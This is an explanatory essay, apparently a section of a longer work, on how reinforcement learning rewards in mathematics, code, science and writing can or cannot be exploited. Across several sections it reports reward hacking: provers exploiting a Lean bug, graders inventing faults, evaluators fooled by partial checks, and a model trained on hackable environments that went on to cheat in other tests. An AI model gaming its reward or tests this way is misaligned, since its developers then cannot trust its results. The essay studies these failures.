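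AlphaZero must choose a move before its opponent replies, whereas AlphaProof can keep extending a single search until it finds a proof or disproof, or reaches its computing limit. Training then makes the tactics from successful attempts more likely and improves the estimates of remaining proof length.

### The 2024 Olympiad and its cost

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. One of the three was the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The two systems together scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

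Experts translated the problems for AlphaProof into Lean by hand, and each of its solutions took two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property. Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each of these, and AlphaProof tried to refute them in searches of up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. A reliable checker can make an unreliable source of guesses useful, as long as the wrong guesses are easy to refute.

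Hubert and colleagues also measured how results on past IMO problems (excluding geometry) and on the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, improved with more computation. A TPU day is one day of computation on one of Google's TPU chips.

| Average computation per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
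| 50 TPU days, with test-time reinforcement learning | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with test-time reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last step in the table took ten times the computation and added 4.4 percentage points on the IMO problems. The computation figures exclude about 80,000 TPU days for the main training and 100,000 for translating the problems. Even with an exact reward, AlphaProof's results varied by subject. With test-time reinforcement learning, it solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

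### Errors in formal statements

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement may not express what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone asks whether two different whole numbers can have a difference of zero. They can't. A careless translation might ask for natural numbers a and b with

a ≠ b and a − b = 0.

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The numbers 2 and 3 therefore give a valid proof of the formal statement, although the answer to the original question is no. Declaring a and b as integers would fix the error.

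Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such errors in five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. Automated checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a formal demonstration of a fault, such as a counterexample. Many variants contain the same problems, so these counts are not error rates. Some statements omitted a necessary condition or allowed zero where the original problem concerned positive numbers. Others had contradictory assumptions, from which a prover can derive anything. Correcting such faults raised some provers' scores and lowered those of others.

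Mistranslation is more dangerous when the policy writes the formal statement itself, because the policy could earn a reward by choosing an easier statement. The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, trained a model both to translate problems and to prove them. The team found that some translations changed a problem's meaning, and used a language model to filter them out. This filter is a learned judge, so it can make mistakes that the kernel cannot detect.

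### Faults in the checker

A prover can also be rewarded without proving the formal statement. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug allowed the "apply?" tactic to report success when no theorem had passed the kernel's normal check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. These cases show that models can find such faults, but not how strongly training reinforced the use of this one.

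Other weaknesses come from trusting more than the kernel. The tactic "native_decide" relies on Lean's compiler, where bugs have allowed proofs of a contradiction. A file can also declare the desired result as an axiom and cite it as the proof, or alter the theorem before proving it. The LongCat team's checks compare the structure of each submission with the original statement to catch such changes. The Lean community has released a tool, comparator, that permits only a conservative set of axioms and blocks risky tactics.

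Faults in a proof checker are easier to repair than errors in a reward model. Once developers have fixed the checker, they can rerun it on every old proof and discard those that fail, without anyone having to judge the proofs again.

### No reward for an interesting theorem

A proof checker accepts any correct proof, whether the theorem is deep or trivial. If a developer rewarded a system for every new theorem it proved, the system could collect rewards indefinitely by proving that 48,173 + 1 = 48,174, then that 48,174 + 1 = 48,175, and so on.

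AlphaProof avoids this problem because it works on statements supplied by others. The matchmaker's "interestingness" ranking reflects only whether AlphaProof solves a statement some of the time, not whether a mathematician would care about it. Hubert and colleagues note that research also involves building theories and adding new concepts, whereas competition problems use a known library of ideas. They describe giving AI a sense of mathematical taste as an open research question.

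### Learned graders for written proofs

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean's kernel can't check. People also can't grade enough of these proofs for large-scale training. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," the mathematician Terence Tao said in 2025, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, instead trained a language model as a grader. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had experts score a sample of these as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader had to describe any faults and predict the expert's score s. Its reward, provided that it used the right format, was

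1 − |predicted score − s|.

This reward was also exploitable. If an expert had given a proof 0.5, the grader could get the full reward by predicting 0.5 and inventing a fault to justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to rate whether the reported faults existed and supported the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by that rating. The average rating of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. However, the second grader's ratings were used both to train the first grader and to measure its improvement, so part of the rise could reflect the second grader's mistakes.

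The proof-writing policy also had to assess its own work. Its reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the self-assessment. If the second grader finds the self-assessment's reasoning fully justified, the formula gives:

| Grader's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

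The policy therefore does better by admitting a flaw than by hiding it, as long as the grader notices the flaw.

As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the second grader to check any faults it reported. If the second grader confirmed none, they labelled the proof correct. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with those of experts in quality checks.

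A proof in Lean needs only one check, but a grader may have to be run many times to catch a flaw. As with ensembles of reward models, this repetition doesn't help with errors that all the runs share. If each of 64 runs has an independent 10% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the grader never recognises that kind of flaw, every run will miss it and the process will add a false label to the training data.

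Human experts graded the final competition results, so they are better evidence than the model's own scores. After many rounds of grading and revision, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Learned rewards can evidently support much progress on written proofs. But the hardest Olympiad problems remained difficult for the model, and Shao and colleagues present research-level mathematics as a goal for future work.

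An OpenAI model also solved five problems from the 2025 IMO with written proofs, which former medallists graded. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation per problem but gave no technical details. The result therefore can't be attributed to a learned grader or to a proof checker.

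### Research results in 2026

By 2026, models had moved from competitions to open research problems. In August, OpenAI announced ten new results from an internal version of its Astra model. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's explanation that the model found the arguments first and formalised them in Lean afterwards. Lean checked the finished arguments, but the explanation doesn't show whether Lean's verdicts were used as a reward in training.

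In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said finding the solution took 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the formal proof in Lean did not match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A correct formal proof may therefore leave the written proof unchecked.

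On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had expanded these evaluations because its existing mathematics benchmarks could no longer measure improvement.

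About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs not formalized in Lean contain errors, possibly serious ones.

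Formal checking also doesn't establish whether the results matter. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found only seven relevant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the problems itself, and that OpenAI did not answer a question about this. The company has not disclosed the model's name either, and a Lean proof added to a manuscript doesn't show how the model was trained, so these results can't be credited to any particular kind of reward.

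Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it.

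## Which domains can progress as AlphaZero did

The results for games, reward models and program-checked tasks suggest an argument about which domains AI can master:

1. Surpassing people by as much as AlphaZero did requires optimisation far beyond human examples.
2. That much optimisation breaks an exploitable reward, because the policy eventually finds outputs that score well and fail the true objective.
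3. Therefore, only domains with a reward that is hard to exploit can progress as Go and chess did.

According to this conclusion, a domain needs an exact reward to progress as AlphaZero did. The conclusion would be weakened if a domain progressed very far on an exploitable reward. Some writers also claim that an exact reward is enough, so that AI will master any task with a good automatic check. A domain that had an exact reward but stayed stuck would be evidence against that claim.

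### Verifiable tasks and grounded rewards

Karpathy's *Verifiability* (November 2025) compared AI with the computers of the 1980s. Programmers then automated tasks they could specify step by step, whereas training now automates tasks whose results a program can check. Karpathy argued that a system can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt rewarded automatically. Ability at other tasks has to come from imitation or from generalisation, which he described as "fingers crossed". He used this to explain why language models improve quickly at mathematics and programming and more slowly at tasks that need common sense.

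None of the three conditions requires the reward to be hard to exploit. The boat race in CoastRunners meets all of them, and so does a frozen reward model. Karpathy gives time spent watching videos as an example of a verifiable task. A company can measure viewing time exactly and train a system to increase it, but people may spend hours on videos they later regret watching.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposed a similar rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). According to his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Others are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but testing whether it improves health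 takes years. Preparation, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem, can make checking easier.

Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. The fourth property, tracking quality, is the most similar to resistance to exploitation, but a verifier that tracks quality closely before training may stop doing so once the policy learns to trigger its errors.

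As evidence, Wei points out that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. He also observes that it would be hard for a benchmark without the first four properties to become popular. If so, the list of solved benchmarks would look much the same whether or not AI was progressing on tasks that are hard to verify.

Wei explains the law mainly by speed, because a fast and informative check allows many useful training steps. However, a fast check isn't necessarily hard to exploit. An LLM judge returns a verdict in seconds but can be fooled, while a large clinical trial takes years and is much harder to fool.

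*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives another reason to distrust human judgements as rewards. It contrasts *grounded* rewards, which come from the effects of an action, with *human prejudgement*, in which an expert rates the action before anyone knows its effects. For a cake, a grounded reward could come from someone who eats it and reports whether it was tasty, while a prejudgement would come from an expert who predicts the taste from the recipe. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits performance, because the system can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues.

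This ceiling would exist even if the reward model predicted the experts' preferences perfectly. If the experts consistently prefer plan A to a better plan B, more optimisation only makes the policy choose A more reliably.

A grounded reward can still be easy to exploit. Silver and Sutton's examples of grounded signals include profit, likes and exam results, and people already know how to raise all of these by undesirable means. They suggest that a neural network could combine such signals according to a user's goal, and that the user's satisfaction could be used to correct the network over time. The network would again be a learned reward, although its inputs would be measurements. They compare the corrections to the way people change a target when they see others gaming it, and concede that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

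The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that Karpathy called reward functions "super sus" and easy to game. But he expected reinforcement learning to keep growing, considered it better than imitating human answers, and saw promise in environments where models can act and observe the consequences. In his review of 2025, Karpathy (2025) described RLVR as the new major stage in training language models.

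### Progress with learned rewards

AlphaProof's training went far beyond human examples. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. A reward based on human judgement can also take a policy beyond its judges' own performance, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. The policy can improve up to the limit of what its judges can recognise, possibly well beyond what they can do. DeepSeekMath-V2, for instance, learned from a grader trained on experts' scores and beat the best human result in a Putnam competition. Silver and Sutton therefore go too far when they write that agents trained on human data and preferences cannot go beyond existing human knowledge.

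The second premise is most secure when the reward stays fixed. Against a frozen reward model, quality usually rises and then falls, but the fall may come late enough for the gains to matter. Developers can change the reward during training, as DeepSeek did when it retrained its proof grader on new proofs. The premise then holds only if the policy finds errors in the reward faster than the developers can fix them.

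Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained several base models with the same optimisation method and number of prompts, varying only the source of the prompts and how the answers were rewarded. Training with a reward model on open-ended prompts substantially improved conversation and also brought large gains in reasoning and programming. Training with verifiable rewards improved reasoning, but its gains in open-ended conversation levelled off far below the reward model's.

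In these runs, the exploitable reward worked better for broad improvement, which suggests that useful progress doesn't come only from exact rewards. But the number of prompts was fixed, and the comparison doesn't show how either reward would behave over a much longer run. A reward model could produce more improvement at the beginning and still fail under the amount of optimisation that AlphaZero received.

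A developer can also turn an open-ended task into one that a program can check. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes a method that gives the policy a prompt with several candidate responses and rewards it for choosing the right one. In preliminary experiments, training only on such questions substantially improved reasoning on open-ended tasks. The policy can't raise its reward by padding an answer, since it only picks an option, but it could still learn to pick the longest option if better responses tend to be longer. The check is exact, but someone has to decide which response is best, and the answer key may contain the same biases as a reward model's training data.

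### Transfer from mathematics and programming

An exact reward might be unnecessary in most domains if training on checkable tasks improved everything else. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested this for models trained on mathematics. Across model families and sizes, models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains to other tasks much better than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often lost abilities. This is good evidence for some transfer, but the comparison is with imitation. Yin and colleagues found that training on the open-ended task itself improved conversation much more than transfer did.

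Karpathy's *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026) gives examples of how uneven the results can be. A leading model might reorganise 100,000 lines of code, yet advise a user who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Karpathy also recalls that OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributes this to a large amount of chess data in GPT-4's training, though some people saw it as general progress. If he is right, an improvement that looks like transfer can come from direct training that users don't know about.

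Bad habits can transfer too. The model that Anthropic trained on hackable environments also cheated and misbehaved in tests outside them. If developers rely on checkable tasks to improve a model's behaviour elsewhere, errors in the checks may affect what it does far beyond mathematics and programming.

### Exact rewards that teach too little

A policy learns from a reward only if it sometimes earns it, so even a perfect proof checker is of little use on a famous open problem if every attempt fails. DeepSeek's checkers scored about 5.3 million responses during the training of R1-Zero. With that many attempts at one problem, a policy that solves it once in a million tries would succeed about five times, while a policy that solves it once in a billion tries would have only a 0.5% chance of succeeding at all.

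Partial credit can make a search more effective. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for ways to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Scoring arrangements by the distances between cylinders led to faster and more successful searches. A count of touching cylinders may give a near miss and a hopeless arrangement the same score. The distance-based score is a proxy, because an arrangement with small gaps everywhere can score well without solving the problem, but an exact check of the final arrangement can reject any false success.

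Slow trials are harder to avoid. A laboratory that measured 96 molecules a week would need almost 9,000 years to measure 44 million, the number of chess games AlphaZero played in training. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials can't be finished overnight, and think the time needed for physical experiments may slow AI's self-improvement.

Even in some games, an exact result was not enough for training. In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top human league, began by imitating recorded human games, although Silver and Sutton list StarCraft II among the games that reinforcement learning mastered through self-play. AlphaStar's later training included a penalty for moving away from this human-like policy, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. Two players who act at random in StarCraft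 will rarely build an army, let alone attack with it, so they learn very little about good play from a win or a loss. AlphaZero could start from random moves because chess and Go have far fewer choices at each turn and much shorter games.

StarCraft is consistent with the first claim, because AlphaStar still needed an exact outcome to go beyond imitation. But it also shows that a reward that is almost impossible to exploit can still be hard for an untrained agent to learn from.

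### Algorithms and mathematical constructions

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for programs and mathematical objects that score highly on an automatic test. In each round, a language model writes variations of the best programs found so far, and an evaluator runs and scores them. The process changes the programs but not the language model's weights, so it resembles repeated best-of-n sampling more than AlphaZero's training.

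Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far, and is scored on the best one it finds. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

One of the 67 problems tried with AlphaEvolve is to find the largest constant for which a certain inequality holds for every non-negative function. Each function gives a ratio that the constant can't exceed, so a function with a lower ratio proves a better upper bound. AlphaEvolve beat the best published bound of 1.50992 using a cheap language model and a few US dollars' worth of model calls.

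The reward here is the objective, as it is in Go, provided that the evaluator checks every condition. Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon" when the evaluator did not. One cause was that it checked a condition only at separate points when the condition had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers, cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, although it equals −1 halfway between them.

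Across the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. Georgiev and colleagues think it is best at finding constructions that mathematicians could have found with enough time, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. It mostly helps with one side of a problem, because an example can prove that a bound is no higher than some value, but no number of examples can prove that a better example doesn't exist.

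Sometimes the evaluator can test only part of a claim. For *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, Georgiev and colleagues wanted constructions that work for infinitely many prime numbers, but the evaluator could test only a finite list. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a promising construction, Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, and people had to check them.

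Human knowledge remained important even with a good evaluator. In a related problem about sets of points in a grid of q² points, smaller sets are better. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that sets leaving out about q^(3/2) points exist, but not how to build them, and it eventually found several. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, these sets leave out about 11 times as many points. The researchers also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote its instructions.

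It is less clear how much work a good evaluator takes. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. The two accounts may describe different stages, since finding out what is wrong with an evaluator can take much longer than writing the first version.

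### Molecules and proteins

A chemist looking for a molecule that binds to a certain protein can test only a small share of the candidates in a laboratory. Developers therefore train a network on existing measurements and use its predictions to score new molecules. The predictions take little compute, but an optimiser can exploit their errors just as a language model exploits a reward model.

Suppose that 1,000 of a million molecules bind to the protein, and that a network recognises 90% of the binders but wrongly accepts 1% of the other molecules. It accepts 900 binders and 9,990 molecules that don't bind, about 11 times as many. If a generator earns the same reward for every accepted molecule, the reward does not favour the binders.

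Now the chemist tests 100 of the accepted molecules, and about 8 bind. The roughly 92 failures show where the network is wrong in the region that the generator is searching. Adding them to the training data corrects the network much as self-play corrects AlphaZero's value network. But each round takes the laboratory days or weeks, and the generator can search millions of candidates before the next results arrive.

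Protein designers face the same difficulty when they score a design by whether a structure-prediction network predicts that it will fold into the intended shape. The network learned from natural proteins, so an optimiser may find sequences quite unlike them that score well but don't fold. Designers can find out whether a sequence folds as intended by making the protein and measuring it.

Laboratory tests can be exploited too. Some molecules interfere with the test, for example by glowing when the test uses light to detect binding. A molecule that does bind may still be toxic or fail to reach the right part of the body. Measurement brings the reward closer to the true objective, but only trials in patients measure that objective directly, and it isn't possible to run a million of them.

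### Forecasting real events

A forecasting system can be rewarded by comparing its probabilities with what happens. A common choice is the *Brier score*, which penalises a forecast p by (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
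| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |

The honest forecast earns the highest average reward, whatever the real chance is. The reward doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, so persuasive writing doesn't help. A rule that rewarded only the best forecaster in a tournament could remove this incentive for honesty, because someone who forecast 1 for this event would, in 70% of cases, beat everyone who forecast 0.7.

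However, each outcome contains little information. The average advantage of 0.7 over 0.9 would reach twice its standard error after about 84 independent events of this kind, and separating 0.7 from 0.75 equally well would take about 1,300. Many real events aren't independent, since a single recession can decide hundreds of economic questions.

Developers can avoid the wait by training on past events, but this creates ways to cheat. The model may have read about the outcome during earlier training, or find it in a document that someone edited after the event. It then earns a high reward for remembering or looking up the answer, and may be no better at predicting the future. If the model can choose its own questions, it can choose easy ones. A model with enough influence could even help cause the events it predicted.

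### Software engineering

Software tests give fast feedback on programs, and Karpathy considers this the main reason programming agents improved so quickly. Around December 2025 he noticed that the code they wrote for him had stopped needing corrections. But tests don't check much of what programmers want. Karpathy complains that the code is often bloated, repetitive and fragile even when it works, and suspects that training includes no good reward for elegant code.

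One of Karpathy's examples shows how code with a serious fault can pass a reasonable test. He was building a web application where users logged in through Google and bought credits through Stripe, a payment company. His agent matched purchases to accounts by email address. A test that used the same address for both services would pass, but a customer who used two addresses could pay and receive nothing.

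Wei gives Instagram as an example of a site that takes a team years to build, but that any layperson can quickly verify works. A layperson would notice a missing photograph, but probably not a security hole or a database that will fail when the number of users doubles. Writing a short function to an exact specification is therefore close to Go, but building a system that people have to maintain for years is much less like it.

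### Scientific research

Agents can already beat human experts on some narrow research tasks with a measurable goal, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could also do research without such a measure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data no longer resembles the data a model was built for.

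For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

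The agents' judgement about the research was much worse. They proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own first ideas, but rejected them after small tests on unsuitable data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had similar results.

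This pattern fits the argument from exploitability, because running a program gives immediate feedback when the code crashes but none when the experiment fails to answer the question. But nobody in this study trained an agent on research quality, so the study can't show that such training would fail. The sample is also small, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers.

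The agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and these reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to quick progress if developers used it as a reward. They had only two papers, both bad, so they couldn't determine whether the reviewer could tell good papers from bad or rejected everything.

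The agents' response to the reviews suggests how training on reviews might go wrong. The agents added warnings and narrowed their claims until the paper could pass as honest, but they rarely reconsidered the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the sense of hidden or misrepresented results. However, a policy trained on the review score could learn to write papers that are hard to object to but not worth reading.

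Acceptance by human reviewers would also be an unreliable reward. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. At an acceptance rate of 25%, which fits these figures, a paper that one committee rejects still has a 17% chance with another. An agent that can write papers with little effort could therefore gain acceptances by submitting many mediocre ones.

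### Writing

Different writing tasks have very different rewards. Someone writing assembly instructions could find out how many readers put the chair together correctly. For a novel, sales and reading time are measurable but only loosely related to quality, and critics disagree. Silver and Sutton would count a reader's report after finishing the book as grounded, since it describes an effect of the writing. But such reports are slow to collect, and a reader's enjoyment is only one of the things a novelist may want.

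Karpathy suggests that a council of LLM judges could give reasonable rewards for writing. This would be cheap enough for large-scale training, but it is a learned reward of the kind he dismissed as a "vibe check" in 2024. The judges can make the same mistakes, and giving them a rubric doesn't remove the problem, as the experiment with medical questions showed.

The results of Yin and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may still be useful for a limited amount of training. No experiment has shown, using independent readers, that writing keeps improving under an LLM judge for anything like the length of AlphaZero's training.

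### A comparison of domains

The table compares domains by the reward that developers can most easily use. The entries for molecules and forecasting are based on reasoning about the reward rather than on measured training runs.

| Domain | Closeness of reward to objective | Cost of one trial | Ways to cheat | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Identical if the aim is to win | About 4 seconds of one TPU for a chess game | None within the rules | AlphaZero overtook champion programs within hours |
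| Formal mathematics | Identical for the formal statement | Minutes to hundreds of TPU days per problem | Mistranslated statements, faults in the checker | AlphaProof solved 3 of 6 Olympiad problems |
| Algorithms and constructions | Identical or very close if the evaluator is complete | Seconds to hours of computing | Conditions that the evaluator only partly checks | Georgiev and colleagues improved several results among 67 problems |
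| Molecules and proteins | Loose for a network's score, closer for a measurement | Under a second for a score, days or weeks for a measurement | Errors in the network, interference with the test | Base rates and the known faults of learned rewards |
| Forecasting | Very close with a suitable scoring rule | Days to years of waiting | Leaked answers, easy questions | Properties of the Brier score |
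| Software engineering | Close for small functions, partial for large systems | Seconds to hours of computing | Gaps in the tests, access to hidden tests | An attacker found wrong fixes that passed on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks |
| Open-ended research | Loose | Days, thousands of dollars and an expert's time | Many weak submissions, papers written to disarm reviewers | Kirgis and colleagues' agents scored 2 and 1 out of 6 |
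| Writing | Loose for most purposes | Seconds with an LLM judge, longer with a reader | Length, flattery, errors that judges share | Judges without a rubric preferred untrained answers on 78.4% of medical prompts |

### Disputed classifications

Researchers disagree about how many domains can have a good reward. Silver and Sutton think measurable signals are abundant in health, education and climate science, but *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists clinical medicine, complex biology, ecosystems and social science among the fields that often lack cheap, clear and low-noise evaluators.

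A field may have plenty of measurements and no good reward. Silver and Sutton propose that a health assistant could learn partly from a user's resting heart rate. This is easy to measure every day, but a drug that slows the heart would improve it without making the user any fitter. The user's lifespan is much closer to the objective, but takes decades to measure.

Karpathy now thinks that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that domains differ in how hard this is. But if a council of LLM judges counts as verification, verifiability no longer distinguishes Go from summarising an article, which was the point of his original comparison. For long training, the important property of a check is how much optimisation it can withstand, and developers usually learn this only by optimising against it.

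He also thinks verifiability explains only part of the unevenness in what models can do, which he attributes to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". AI companies build more training environments for programming because programming is valuable, and leave out other tasks that a program could check just as well. A summary of his talk, which a language model wrote and Karpathy read before posting, describes this as roughly the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value.

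These factors are hard to separate. Programming is easy to test, profitable and well represented on the internet, so we can't tell from its rapid progress which of the three mattered most. A better test would compare tasks that received similar investment and differed mainly in how exploitable their rewards were. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of AI research depends on open-ended questions and how much consists of improving a number that a program can measure.
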